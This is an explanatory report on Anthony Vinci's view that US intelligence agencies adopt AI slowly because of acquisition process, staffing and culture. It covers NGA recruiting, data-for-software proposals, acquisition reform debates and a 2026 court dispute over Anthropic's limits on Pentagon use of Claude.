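# Anthony Vinci on why US defense and intelligence agencies are slow to adopt AI

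## Who is Anthony Vinci, and what was the job at the NGA?

Anthony Vinci, a former intelligence officer and startup founder, argues that US defense and intelligence agencies are slow to adopt artificial intelligence mainly because of their processes, staffing and culture, and less because of the technology itself. Since 2017 he has made this argument and proposed that agencies get far more of their technology from the commercial market and from young companies. He developed these views while working at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), where he became the first chief technology officer in 2018.

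### The agency and its images

The NGA produces geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which is drawn from satellite images, maps and other data tied to a place. The opening remarks at a 2016 congressional hearing (transcript hosted by the Federation of American Scientists) described products ranging from highly classified assessments to unclassified maps. They also mentioned less familiar work, such as help after hurricanes and earthquakes, support for the Super Bowl, and data for the Global Positioning System.

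Congress created the agency's predecessor in 1996 by merging the military's mapping agency with image-analysis offices, including the CIA's, and the agency has had a mix of customers ever since. In an interview the agency published, *NGA Office of Ventures and Innovation explained* (Wilson, 2017), Vinci gave the examples of a president deciding what to do about the South China Sea and a soldier choosing between the front and back doors of a house. The NGA therefore belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, the group of US agencies that collect and analyze intelligence. The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence both have a say in its budget and in the choice of its director, which complicates new ideas. When Vinci wanted to lend agency data to companies in 2017, he had to work out the details with both sides, according to Nextgov's *NGA Wants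 Bleeding-Edge Tech and Talent* (2017).

Satellite images were once scarce. Robert Cardillo, who started as an imagery analyst in 1983 and directed the NGA from 2014 to 2019, described the old system in *New Frontiers in Intelligence*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel in late 2025. A person with a top-secret clearance asked a top-secret question, a top-secret satellite took the picture, and the answer went back to that one person. The government owned nearly all the satellites, and analysts could read the pictures by eye.

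Vinci told Pomerleau (2018), in *Here's how one agency is redefining the role of CTO*, that commercial satellite companies photograph the same places so often that people cannot look at every image. Software has to do the first pass, flagging what has changed since the last picture or picking out objects such as vehicles. Vinci favored deep learning, in which engineers train a program on large sets of examples until it recognizes such things reliably.

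In NGA's *GEOINT 2018 Symposium* (2018), a conference speech, the speaker recalled projecting that the agency would need eight million analysts to read all the expected imagery by hand, and joked that it would be about 7.999 million short. That figure assumes someone needs to examine every image, which is doubtful, so it isn't a reliable staffing estimate. Still, the volume of data put real pressure on the agency. Vinci would not tell Nextgov how much data the NGA held, but the outlet put it at hundreds of petabytes at least, and one petabyte could hold the digital contents of the Library of Congress 15 times over. By spring 2018, the agency had a target of automating 75 percent of its work within five years.

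### How an agency buys technology

Agencies have to go through a long administrative process, which officials call acquisition, to get such software to analysts. An office first writes down what it needs, and more senior officials confirm that the need is worth funding. The need then has to go into a budget, which agencies draw up well over a year before they can spend the money. If an office found a promising new algorithm in the spring of 2018, the earliest budget with room for it was the one for the fiscal year starting in October 2019, unless managers took money from something else. Congress also grants money for particular purposes, so agencies ordinarily cannot use research funds to run a finished tool.

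The next step is the contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard federal rulebook for purchasing, officials usually publish a request, companies bid, the officials score the bids, and a losing company can file a protest that delays the process. After the contract is signed, a responsible official must still accept the security risk in writing before the software can go on a government network. For classified work, the company also needs staff with clearances and often a secure building. Testers then try the product with real users and real data. If it passes and the agency wants to keep it, the last step is to make it a program of record, a product with its own continuing line in the budget. Without that line, the tool depends on trial funding, and many good prototypes are abandoned when that funding ends.

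An other transaction agreement differs from this route mainly at the contract stage. It is a contract outside the standard rulebook that defense agencies use to buy research and prototypes quickly. The agency and the company negotiate most of the terms themselves, including who owns the resulting software, and the company does not have to adopt the government's special accounting methods. For prototypes, the law generally requires that a firm new to defense work play a significant part or that the companies share the cost. If the agency held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeded, the agency can buy the product in quantity without a second competition. The product still needs security approval and a budget line, so an agency can sign an agreement within weeks or months and still have no way to pay for the product two years later.

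The NGA could also work with companies through cooperative research agreements (NDU Press, 2018). Under these agreements, a company gets access to the agency's experts and sometimes to its imagery, storage and computing power, while the agency gets an early look at the company's technology. The company receives no government money, which limits the appeal for a startup that needs revenue.

The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Community's Acquisition Revolution* describes how many startups with useful products gave up on intelligence contracting because it was so slow and opaque. Vinci also complained about speed, and wanted it to take only weeks to get from contract to daily use. In his interviews from the NGA years, however, he spoke of process in general terms and did not criticize particular purchasing rules, so the details above come from the system itself rather than from him.

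### From Iraq to the NGA

Vinci entered intelligence in his twenties as a case officer, someone who finds and recruits human sources. True Spies' *Anthony Vinci on the Fourth Intelligence Revolution* (2025) places him at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service. CNAS's *Anthony Vinci* lists postings in Iraq, Africa and Asia and a doctorate in international relations from the London School of Economics. He then left for business and founded Findyr, which used people on the ground around the world to gather data that satellites miss. George Mason University's *Anthony Vinci* lists a second company, Leviathan Analytics, which worked on AI and geospatial data.

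Cardillo met Vinci through a friend of a friend and first put him on the director's outside advisory board. Cardillo told the CFR audience that the other members were former directors and leaders, and that Vinci sounded different within seconds. In November 2016, Cardillo and Vinci met in New York with Sue Gordon, then the NGA's deputy director, to discuss trading the agency's data. Trajectory Magazine's *NGA Offers Data for Partnerships* (2017) describes the idea as giving companies access to data in return for new tools. Vinci would leave Findyr to set this up.

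Cardillo wanted an outsider because he worried about what he called the "mental legacy" of the agency's past success. His staff knew that commercial satellites and drones existed, but they took pride in methods that had worked for decades. Cardillo said he shared that pride, but he feared it would keep them from asking whether those methods would go on working. Someone with the same training was unlikely to ask either. Vinci has described his own usefulness in much the same way. He told Kalb (2025), in *Q&A with Anthony Vinci*, that he could look at what career officials thought normal and see a faster way to do it. He was not a complete outsider, since he had already served as an intelligence officer. Even so, Cardillo recalled that some staff pictured him in a dark cloak with a scythe, coming to eliminate the humans.

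Vinci started on January 30, 2017, as director of plans and programs. Intelligence Community News' *NGA appoints new director of plans and programs* describes the post as covering future concepts and collaboration across the agency. Cardillo said at the time that he expected help with "agile acquisition", among other things. Vinci later became associate director for capabilities, though the public record gives no clear starting date. That job may have been the most powerful of the three. According to George Mason University, he oversaw the NGA's offices of technology, research, contracting, financial management, program development, innovation and strategy. His comments on slow purchasing therefore come from someone who oversaw an agency's purchasers for a time. He also sat on the senior steering group of Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to have software find objects in drone video.

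Chief technology officer was Vinci's last post at the NGA, and accounts of its dates conflict. Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, gives 2017 to 2019 in *From OSS to AI*, his review of Vinci's book. Reports from the time give a much shorter span. C4ISRNET's *NGA's first chief technology officer steps down* (2018) dates the appointment to February 2018, and Fouche (2018), in the agency's release *NGA announces new research director, departure of CTO*, says Vinci left on July 7 of that year. Gerstell's 2017 matches Vinci's arrival at the agency, but nothing in the agency's announcements about him matches 2019. Vinci's own account is also imprecise, since he told Kalb that he came back into government as chief technology officer, although he first spent about a year in other posts.

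The shorter dates are the reliable ones, and they matter for judging his testimony. Vinci spent a little over seventeen months at the NGA, about five of them as technology chief. A new need takes roughly that long to reach its first regular budget, so he can't have seen many of his own projects go through the full process.

After the NGA, Vinci worked at Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund manager, and Cerberus Capital Management, a private investment firm. He is now an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and co-founder and chief executive of Vico. Vico sells AI for forecasting and analysis, so he stands to gain if agencies take his advice. He told Kalb that Vico is doing what he had tried to do at the NGA, when "the technology was not quite ready". This is in slight tension with the thesis that process and people were the main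 trouble, since by his own account the technology caused at least some of the delay in 2018.

### A technology chief outside the IT department

Many federal agencies had chief technology officers before 2018. Vinci told C4ISRNET that April that the NGA's was different because it reported to the director and deputy director, though one might have expected it to report to the chief information officer. A chief information officer has to keep networks running and secure, and a technology chief in that department would tend to share those priorities.

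Vinci told Pomerleau that the job had a few main parts. He advised the two leaders on where technology was heading, especially commercial technology. As an "evangelist", he traveled a lot to ask military and intelligence customers what they needed and tell them what had become possible. He also worked on changes across the agency's departments, some of which, he said, had "nothing to do with technology".

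That last part explains the reporting line. Suppose a program can spot new buildings at an airfield. Analysts need training to judge when it is wrong, managers need to redesign the work around it, and recruiters need to find people who can maintain it. None of those people work for the chief information officer. Only the director can give orders to all of their bosses, so a technology chief who needs their cooperation needs access to the director. Cardillo made the same point when he announced the appointment, saying the agency must be as committed to fitting the new tools to its people and processes as to the tools themselves. Vinci also pointed to business, where chief technology officers often report directly to the chief executive, and wanted the same arrangement across government.

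The job's weakness was that it relied on influence. Vinci could advise, persuade and coordinate, but by his account the post came with no contracts or money of its own, though he had overseen both as associate director. It therefore depended heavily on the director's backing and on the person holding it. Vinci had also valued the job's separation from the IT department, but that changed within a year of its creation. The agency took about seven months to replace him, and his successor, Mark Munsell, who took over in February 2019, stayed on as deputy head of the chief information officer's directorate, as Intelligence Community News reported in *NGA appoints Mark Munsell as CTO*.

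### Where to find Vinci's argument

The 2017 and 2018 interviews are the closest to Vinci's work at the NGA and cover buying and adopting technology in the most detail. Wilson's interview covers the Office of Ventures and Innovation, which the NGA set up in 2017 to take new tools from first trial to standard use. Nextgov's covers data partnerships and recruiting. The C4ISRNET article and Pomerleau's longer question-and-answer piece share many quotations and appear to come from one interview, so they count as a single source.

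In August 2020 Vinci published an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. In the extract in CNAS's *The Coming Revolution in Intelligence Affairs* (2020), he predicts that machines will spy on other machines, too fast for human-driven intelligence to keep up, and urges US agencies to prepare or lose their edge. His 2025 book, *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution*, also covers China, economic espionage and the exposure of ordinary citizens. Vinci knows the NGA far better than the other agencies, and Gerstell, who liked the book, noticed that most of its examples come from space imagery, with less analysis of the CIA and the National Security Agency.

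Talks and podcasts about the book, including the CFR panel and an event recorded in Hudson Institute's *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution* (2025), ran from October 2025 through the summer of 2026. They mostly cover how AI will change spying and only briefly discuss how an agency might buy it. Vinci's ambitions have grown since 2018, when he was asking for training and new workflows around machine learning. By August 2026, in a podcast interview summarized in Small Wars Journal's *The New Era of Global Espionage* (2026), he wanted agencies to go "all in", with AI collecting, analyzing and distributing intelligence and senior analysts checking its work as they now check a junior colleague's.

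## What does Vinci say stands in the way?

### Algorithms that age in six weeks

Vinci's most concrete complaint is that agencies adopt technology too slowly. In April 2018 he told C4ISRNET that a valuable algorithm might be useless six weeks later because something better had replaced it, while agencies could take "months or even years" to adopt a technology. The six-week figure comes from the reporter's paraphrase, and Vinci named no algorithm that had become obsolete that quickly, so it is only a rough indication of how fast machine learning was changing at the time.

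Suppose a better program for spotting vehicles comes out every six weeks, and one agency takes 26 weeks to buy a program while another takes three. (Both purchase times are illustrative.) The slow agency picks the best program available on the first day, but four better ones have come out by the time analysts get it. If the agency then starts its next purchase, its program is eight versions behind just before the replacement arrives in week 52. The fast agency has its first program running in week three and replaces it with the week-six version by week nine. It uses the best program half the time and is never more than one version behind.

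"Useless" overstates the harm, though. A program that finds 80 of every 100 vehicles still finds 80 after a rival finds 83. The slow agency's bigger loss may be that its analysts spend 23 more weeks searching images by eye, regardless of how fast algorithms become outdated.

An agency could also avoid much of the problem by buying updates along with the program. The company would deliver its newest version in week 26 and another every six weeks after that, and the agency would go through the slow purchase only once. The problem is then partly the form of the contract, since an agency that buys a single version will soon have an outdated one however fast it signs. But someone still has to test each new version and accept its security risk, and if that takes months each time, the updates pile up unused. A contract with one company also doesn't help when another company has the better algorithm,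 which is likely in a fast-moving field. Vinci did count testing as part of the delay, but in his interviews from the NGA years he doesn't discuss update contracts or say which step took the most time.

Project Maven suggests that the existing system could move faster. On the podcast From the Crows' Nest in late 2025, Vinci recalled that the Pentagon team aimed to develop and field its video software within a year, a goal he called "kind of actually crazy at the time". The Defense Department had researched AI for decades without fielding it at that pace. The deputy secretary of defense had set up the team, and Vinci gave much of the credit to Marine colonel Drew Cukor for pushing the project through. Most projects have no such backer, and even Maven's one-year goal was far longer than the weeks Vinci wanted.

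### The valley of death

A quick contract doesn't help if the tool never gets past its trial. Vinci told Wilson in July 2017 that he saw a valley of death at the NGA, meaning a gap between a successful prototype and a funded tool in everyday use. He called it "an issue with any large organization" and said it involved people and process as well as technology.

A few volunteers might test a program that counts ships in a harbor, using clear images and with its engineers in the next room. For everyday use, hundreds of analysts would need accounts and training, the program would have to handle haze and pictures from several satellites, somebody would have to maintain it, and a manager would have to find the money every year. Often the agency also has to retire an old tool. Vinci thought this was in many ways the hardest part, because its users are often customers outside the agency, who may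 not want to switch. In some cases, he said, the NGA might have to plan the change years ahead.

His remark about large organizations implies that purchasing law can't be the whole cause, since big companies also abandon promising trials and they don't buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Agencies therefore shouldn't expect to escape the problem by copying business. Government does have an extra difficulty, because a company can usually move money to a successful trial within the year, while an agency may have to wait for its next budget. Vinci didn't try to separate the problems common to large organizations from those specific to government.

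He also didn't name a good tool that the NGA had lost this way, or say how many there were. The useful number would be how many tools passed their tests and had analysts asking for them but still got no money. A count of abandoned prototypes wouldn't be enough, because the point of a trial is to find out what doesn't work.

### New work and missing skills

Vinci told Pomerleau in 2018 that adopting machine learning was "not just adding an icon to a desktop", because it also took training, recruitment and new ways of working. The NGA's head of analysis described the new work in more detail in a January 2019 interview with the mapping-software company Esri. Experienced analysts carry models in their heads, such as what an air base looks like before an exercise. To automate that judgment, an analyst has to describe the model precisely enough for a data scientist to turn it into code, and the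 data scientist needs to know something about geopolitics and how foreign forces operate.

At the CFR panel, Vinci recalled that the NGA had fewer than ten data scientists who were full-time government employees, and that about 25 percent left each year. He proposed a team of 85, which he said people considered insane.

The turnover helps to explain that reaction. If a quarter of the team leaves every year, growing from ten people to 85 over an assumed two years takes about 90 hires, and staying at 85 takes about 21 more a year. But the turnover rate comes from a team of fewer than ten, where a quarter is about two people, so one resignation more or less would have changed it a lot. A bigger team might also have lost a smaller share of its people.

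The plan the agency announced in December 2017 went beyond hiring 85 data scientists. According to Defense One's *NGA Launches Bold Recruitment Plan to Hire Silicon Valley's Best* (2017), a new Data Corps would have 85 to 100 people, including engineers and data managers, and would draw some of them from the agency's own staff. The agency also wanted up to 200 software developers and up to 50 "explorers", who would stay for one to three years and then go back to industry or academia.

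Pay, relocation and security clearances were obvious obstacles to recruiting. The NGA opened an office in San Francisco, offered recruiting bonuses, and planned to let some newcomers start on unclassified work while they waited for clearance. Vinci said some could begin within 60 days of an offer, which he called "light-speed for government". Telework, already common at technology companies, was still under discussion. He pitched engineers mostly on the work itself. His examples at CFR were locating submarines underwater and spotting satellites before they attack, which he contrasted with building software to push more ads.

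It is unclear whether the Data Corps reached 85. In June 2019, Curran reported for the news site MeriTalk that the NGA had hired about 50 developers, a quarter of its planned maximum. Curran also reported that the Data Corps had hired more "data professionals", but didn't say how many. The corps was still at work that November, when Trajectory Magazine's *Creating Value in Data* covered a talk by Andy Brooks, the agency's chief data scientist, but the article doesn't give a headcount either. Vinci had left the agency about seven months after the announcement, and he didn't say how the story ended when he told it at CFR.

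The partial results lend some support to Vinci's view of skills. Curran reported that Munsell, Vinci's successor, said at the GEOINT Symposium in June 2019 that the new developers understood what was possible and helped the agency describe what it wanted from companies. An agency with few engineers of its own will struggle to judge a company's product, so it can't make up for missing skills just by buying more products. Brooks also put technology "deliberately last" in his talk, after people and data, but he isn't an independent witness because Vinci had helped recruit him.

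### Battleships and analysts

In his August 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Vinci argued that agencies run by human spies may not accept machine-driven intelligence, and he compared them to a navy attached to its battleships. The comparison fits in one respect, because admirals who had made their careers on battleships tended to value aircraft carriers as aids to battleships, useful for scouting and reporting where shells fell. An intelligence chief who rose by recruiting spies could easily value AI only as an aid to spies.

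The comparison is weaker in other respects. Carriers replaced battleships because both did the same job and planes could sink ships from much farther away than guns could. Spies and software often do different jobs. A program can count the missiles in a photograph, but a person close to the government may be the only source on whether it means to fire them. Vinci has since made a similar point in One Decision's *Why AI Is Making Espionage Much More Dangerous* (2026), a podcast interview, where he said that human sources may in some ways become the most valuable kind of intelligence. If people stop trusting anything they see or hear electronically, he said, agencies might need "many more case officers", although he expected the job to "completely change".

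The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the admirals. The US Navy commissioned its first carrier in 1922, when planes were still a poor match for a well-defended battleship at sea, and it had seven fleet carriers when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. Officers had good reasons to prefer battleships in 1922, but most of those reasons no longer held by 1941. The war then settled the question within months. Intelligence agencies seldom get such a clear result, so both attachment to old methods and misplaced enthusiasm for new ones could last longer there.

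Vinci met a different kind of resistance at the NGA, because its analysts had always depended on satellites. Cardillo attributed it to their "mental legacy". Vinci gave a milder account in 2018, telling Pomerleau that people needed reminding that everybody could take part in technology and that it didn't just happen in the IT department.

Vinci also conceded to Wilson in 2017 that some innovations fail and "the people doing it the old way are right". The technology of the time supports his point. FedScoop's *NGA embraces the promise of AI* reported a 2018 conference talk by Valerie Browning of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. She described a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs but was actually checking whether the foreground was snow or grass. An analyst would have been right not to trust a program like that to identify missile launchers. Vinci now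 says the technology wasn't quite ready in those years, so some of what looked like resistance to change was probably sound judgment.

Other staff feared for their jobs, as Cardillo's story about the cloak and scythe suggests. He tried to calm them by proposing that machines answer what, where and when, while people answer why and what next. He also told the CFR audience that a chess master working with a computer was better than anything else. That was true for some years, but today's chess programs are so strong that a human partner adds little. A better reason for calm was that there were too many new images for people ever to look at most of them, so software that did this wasn't taking anyone's job.

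Vinci is no longer very reassuring on this point. On the same panel he said that he "might be wearing the cloak" after all, because he now expects AI to be creative and have some intuition, and that the analyst's role is "radically going to change". He compared future analysts to children who learn long division even though calculators exist. They would still learn to do analysis themselves so that agencies had people who could explain a judgment to a president. Agencies would therefore keep some human analysts, but perhaps far fewer than now.

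The size of the reduction depends on which of two statements by Vinci one uses. In an interview on *From the Crows' Nest*, he predicted that within five years AI would touch more than 90 percent of intelligence. He later set a goal that AI should do 90 percent of it. AI touches a report if it translates one of the sources, but if AI does the report, the person who used to write it has little left to do except check it. JED's summary of the interview, *FTCN Replay* (2025), includes only the prediction.

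Small Wars Journal asked in its summary of his August 2026 interview whether massive downsizing would follow. Vinci had already asked, in talking with Kalb, what intelligence officers will do if AI can carry out their missions, and he predicted a difficult transition. This makes the fear of replacement more reasonable than in 2017. The fear is also a practical problem, because agencies need analysts to put their expertise into a form software can use, and analysts who expect the software to replace them have little reason to help.

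### Risk and secrecy

Vinci has said fairly little about officials' fear of risk, which critics of government often blame. He addressed it most directly on From the Crows' Nest, where he said that AI still makes errors and hallucinates, but "so do people". He wanted agencies to work out how to think about the risk and then use AI in daily work as well as in research.

An agency should first ask whether a program makes more mistakes than analysts doing the same task, since neither will be perfect. But it also matters how the mistakes are spread. If twenty analysts each overlook one launcher in twenty, they will often overlook different ones, and a second analyst can catch what the first missed. If all twenty rely on a program that fails on launchers under a certain kind of netting, they all miss the same launchers, and an enemy who discovers this can use more of that netting. However, engineers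 can correct a program once for everybody, which is much easier than correcting twenty analysts. Vinci gave no error rates for either side, so his comparison with people is a reason to measure them but doesn't show that the software is good enough.

Other people have made stronger statements about official caution. CIA director John Ratcliffe said in mid-2026 that the country can't wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists, as DiMolfetta reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026). Cardillo told the CFR audience that the government should take more risk in granting security clearances and then monitor people more closely. Vinci may well agree with both, but neither argument is his, and Gerstell's review of Vinci's book doesn't mention any argument about risk aversion.

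Vinci has mostly discussed secrecy as an obstacle to sharing information rather than to buying AI. He told From the Crows' Nest that before September 11, 2001, agencies kept a Cold War habit of closing information off in compartments, and that they missed al-Qaeda because of the resulting gaps. At CFR he said that agencies now need to work with companies, nonprofits and ordinary people, and that deciding how to share intelligence with them is probably "the hardest nut to crack". He attributed the difficulty at least partly to security risks, since some of those organizations will employ foreign nationals and a few may be under an adversary's control.

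Secrecy affected AI work at the NGA while Vinci was there. Recruits needed full clearances before they could touch classified data, and in late 2017 the agency was still piloting a cloud system where uncleared people could work with unclassified data, according to Defense One. Companies that can't see classified images can't train their software on them, so a program that did well in a demonstration may do worse on the agency's own images.

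Cardillo has been much blunter than Vinci on this subject. At CFR he said the government's tendency to over-classify was close to "a disease", and called the clearance process "flat broke". The Federation of American Scientists' *Growing Data Collection Inspires Openness at NGA* quotes a speech he gave as NGA director, in which he said that the agency's monopoly on sources and methods had "long since ended" and that it must open up "far more toward the unclassified world". He still thinks some secrets deserve strict protection, but only a small share of what the government classifies.

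## What does Vinci want agencies to do, and what are the risks?

### More bureaucracy, on purpose

Vinci's main remedy for slow agencies was more procedure. "I'm actually trying to build some bureaucracy and some process," he told Pomerleau in 2018. A team that found a promising program had to work out for itself how to get it tested, funded and into analysts' hands. The Office of Ventures and Innovation was supposed to provide a standard process, which Vinci described to Wilson as four steps: incubating, adopting, creating a standard program and decommissioning.

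Suppose a company sells a program that counts aircraft in satellite images, mostly to airlines and insurers. During incubation, a small NGA team tries it on unclassified images and compares its counts with those of experienced analysts. Many programs should fail at this stage, before the agency has committed much to them. If the counts are good, the agency adopts the program, and one group of analysts starts using it in daily work. That requires security approval, training and a decision about who checks doubtful cases. The program then becomes standard, with its own budget line and users across the NGA, and eventually in the military commands and other agencies that rely on GEOINT. Finally, the agency retires whatever it previously used to count aircraft.

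Vinci thought switching off the old tool might be the hardest step, since many of its users work outside the NGA. For example, a military command's planning system might read aircraft counts only in the old tool's format. Vinci said some technology is updated only every five years. If the command updated its system a year ago, the NGA has to run the old tool for four more years or pay someone to convert the new counts. Either way, it pays for more than one tool, and enough cases like this would use up the money for new ones. An agency should therefore ask who depends on the old tool before it adopts the new one.

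The obvious danger is that a new office adds another approval that everybody needs. In *The Mandate to Innovate*, Monaco (2018), then the NGA's chief innovation officer, describes how the agency tried to avoid this. The office added process where there had been too little, with advisers, whom she calls "caddies", to guide employees through the steps. It also housed the staff who oversaw the agency's purchasing, so the people running trials sat with people who knew how to turn a trial into a program. The agency also cut excess process by loosening an old rule that required one senior official to approve every program or contract action above $35 million.

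Funding problems were harder to fix. Monaco writes that managers often set aside funds for new technology without saying exactly what they will buy, which makes those funds easy to cut when budgets tighten. She suggests a more flexible kind of appropriation, which only Congress could create. Without it, a tool could pass every test and still not get the funding to move from development into regular use.

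Monaco doesn't say how many tools had finished all four steps. The office opened only in autumn 2017, so few could have reached a regular budget by the time she wrote. It is unclear how long the office lasted or whether it got tools to analysts any sooner.

### Buying what the market already makes

Vinci wanted much of the technology for this route to come from commercial companies. His case is strongest for satellite imagery. Change-detection software lines up two pictures of the same place, allows for differences in light and season, and marks what is new. Mining companies and insurers can use it too, so a developer can spread the cost over many customers. An agency that orders its own version pays the whole cost and has to wait for a developer to build it.

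The possible time savings are large. Breaking Defense's *Cardillo* reproduces a June 2017 speech in which the NGA director described Beachfront, a service that draws coastlines from commercial satellite images. It mapped a huge river delta in under six minutes, and he said an analyst would have needed five hours. That is about 50 times as fast, but Cardillo didn't say how much correction the result needed. A coastline is also easier to recognize than a hidden missile launcher.

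The NGA had always hired contractors, but Vinci told Pomerleau that it was now dealing with "different types of companies", whose technology moved faster than the agency was used to. Many of them had never thought of an intelligence agency as a customer. According to Monaco, the NGA placed small teams in Silicon Valley and Texas, with some money for trials, to find such companies. The agency also signed an other transaction agreement with a one-person business that had never contracted with it directly. NGA analysts build their own models for particular problems, then have to convert the results by hand into a standard form that colleagues can search. The business offered AI to do the converting. This was a sensible first job for an unknown supplier, since the work was tedious and analysts could check the results. Monaco wrote before anyone knew whether the prototype had succeeded.

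The drawback of commercial products is that companies design them for other customers. Vinci's answer was to start with the users, which was one reason he traveled as technology chief. Monaco gives the example of a team of NGA employees who set out in 2017 to build a route planner for military vehicles, which she compares to the driving app Waze, but for tanks. After talking to users and studying the problem, they found that the agency's road databases didn't fit together well enough for any planner to work, so they fixed the data first. A commercial route planner would probably have failed for the same reason, and the agency would have paid for it before finding out.

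The Pentagon has since adopted much the same preference. In *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved*, Green (2026) describes a "commercial first" policy as one of the foundations of the defense secretary's purchasing reforms.

### Trading data for software

The boldest proposal was for the NGA to lend data to promising companies and get new algorithms or software in return. "If data was oil, NGA would be Saudi Arabia," Vinci said at a conference in 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine. The agency held decades of images that its analysts had already labeled. A startup needs many such examples to train an image-recognition program, and labeling them takes experts a long time. Cardillo called the plan a "data investment brokerage" and put Vinci in charge of it.

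Unlike oil, data isn't used up when it's lent, so the NGA could lend the same images to ten companies and get ten programs back. But a startup gains less from data that nine rivals also have, so the agency might have had to choose between having many partners and having eager ones. Vinci leaned toward being selective. He wanted to "raise boats", he said, "but not all boats", and the agency would check that each partner could keep the data secure.

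Security checks on partners wouldn't have removed the risk. A program trained on the NGA's labels picks up some of what the agency's analysts look for. If the company sells the program, a foreign military could buy a copy and test which disguises evade it. Ownership was another problem. If the company keeps all the rights, taxpayers have subsidized a private product, but if the government takes broad rights, the company may have little left to sell.

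Cardillo admitted that the plan faced many challenges, including declassification, licensing and legal authority. He told reporters that the NGA would set up a separate corporation run by an outsider, but that he first needed money and permission from the House and Senate intelligence and armed services committees.

By November 2018 the result was much more modest. Monaco describes GEOWorks, a public website that the agency built in eight weeks. It offered mostly mapping data, such as terrain heights and navigational information, which users could work with on the site but not download. Students and some developers might find that useful, but it wasn't the store of labeled images that had made the plan attractive. The NGA was also trying out the idea through cooperative research agreements. Monaco reports that companies showed broad interest and that the question of who would own the results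 needed careful thought. She doesn't mention the corporation, and it is unclear whether any company ever gave the NGA a finished algorithm in exchange for data.

### Technology chiefs and private spies

Vinci wanted a senior technology chief in every agency, and he told Pomerleau that these chiefs should work together regularly, as chief information officers already did. They might share testing, for example, so that six agencies interested in the same aircraft-counting program wouldn't all need to test it from scratch.

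The idea has the same weakness as Vinci's post at the NGA, which had no money of its own. An alternative is to give a senior official authority over purchasing, as Cardillo did in the agency's later reorganization. He chose his deputy director, who could approve a program and also had the rank to make departments cooperate. An agency that already has someone like that may not gain much from another senior adviser.

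Since his 2025 book came out, Vinci has talked less about buying products and more about working alongside companies. CNAS's *Spies, Satellites & Startups* (2026) lists the subjects of a July talk, including private firms that produce intelligence from public sources and the legal guardrails governments need when such firms are involved. These firms' reports are harder to check than software. An agency can test an aircraft-counting program on pictures where it already knows the count, but if it buys a finished report on a foreign air force, it has to trust the firm's sources and methods or redo much of the work to check them.

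### Could faster buying cost more and work less well?

In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (October 2025), Toh and Gledhill argued against bills then before Congress that would loosen the Pentagon's purchasing rules. Toh works at the Brennan Center for Justice and Gledhill at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. They wrote about military purchasing in general, but several of their points apply to Vinci's program.

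One risk is higher prices. On large contracts, the law can require a company to certify its cost and pricing data, which matters most when the company has no competitor. Commercial products are exempt, on the theory that the open market keeps their prices down. But Congress has stretched "commercial" to cover products "of a type" that the public uses. According to Toh and Gledhill, the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine doubled after the engine gained commercial status. They also point to Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyze images and other sensor data. The Army buys it under commercial licenses, even though it has to handle classified information that no ordinary customer has.

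Suppose airlines pay $100,000 a year for the aircraft-counting program. If the company asks the NGA for $300,000, the agency can see that something is wrong. But if the company retrains the program to find missile launchers, the NGA may be the only customer, with no other price to compare. Buying commercial products therefore protects the agency's budget best when it takes them as they are. Vinci said almost nothing about price in his interviews from the NGA years.

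Toh and Gledhill also worry about testing. The Pentagon's spending through other transaction agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. One of the Senate proposals would have let it go straight to large-scale production without a prototype, and another would have relied more on companies to test their own products. As a warning, they cite the Army's augmented-reality headset, which Microsoft developed under an agreement they value at $22 billion. Four years into the project, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials still hadn't defined how satisfied soldiers had to be with the headset. After seven years and $1.5 billion, the Army had no effective prototype.

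This example is stronger evidence against quick contracts than against Vinci's four steps. He wanted agencies to start with the user and to test a tool before making it standard. A team that did both would have asked early on whether soldiers could tolerate wearing the device. The price safeguards needn't conflict with his goals either. Toh and Gledhill cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts don't require certified data, so dropping the requirement wouldn't speed up most of them.

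Testing does conflict with Vinci's goal of getting from contract to daily use in weeks. Three weeks of testing in July can't show how well an image-recognition program copes with snow. A staged release would help, with analysts at first using the program only in conditions where it had passed its tests. *The New Iron Triangle*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), suggests that reliability and speed could support each other. That is plausible over several years, because analysts who trust one program will be quicker to try the next. It is less likely to persuade an official who is judged on this year's deadlines, and CFR notes that the Pentagon's recent reforms include scorecards for cutting the time it takes to award contracts and deliver products.

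### When a supplier sets limits

A company with plenty of other customers can refuse the government, as the AI company Anthropic did in a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Vincent (2026) recounts in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that Anthropic's Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on classified government networks. Early in 2026, Pentagon leaders demanded the right to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human intervention. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation effectively barred defense contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

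Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts under different laws, winning one case and losing the other. In August, a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation 2–1. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the contract allowed.

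Anthropic had argued that it can't control its models once they are in classified systems, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That doesn't fully answer the majority's concern, because a company with no access to the copy an agency is running can still decide how the next version behaves. The agency could refuse the update, but not for long if Vinci is right about how quickly AI becomes outdated.

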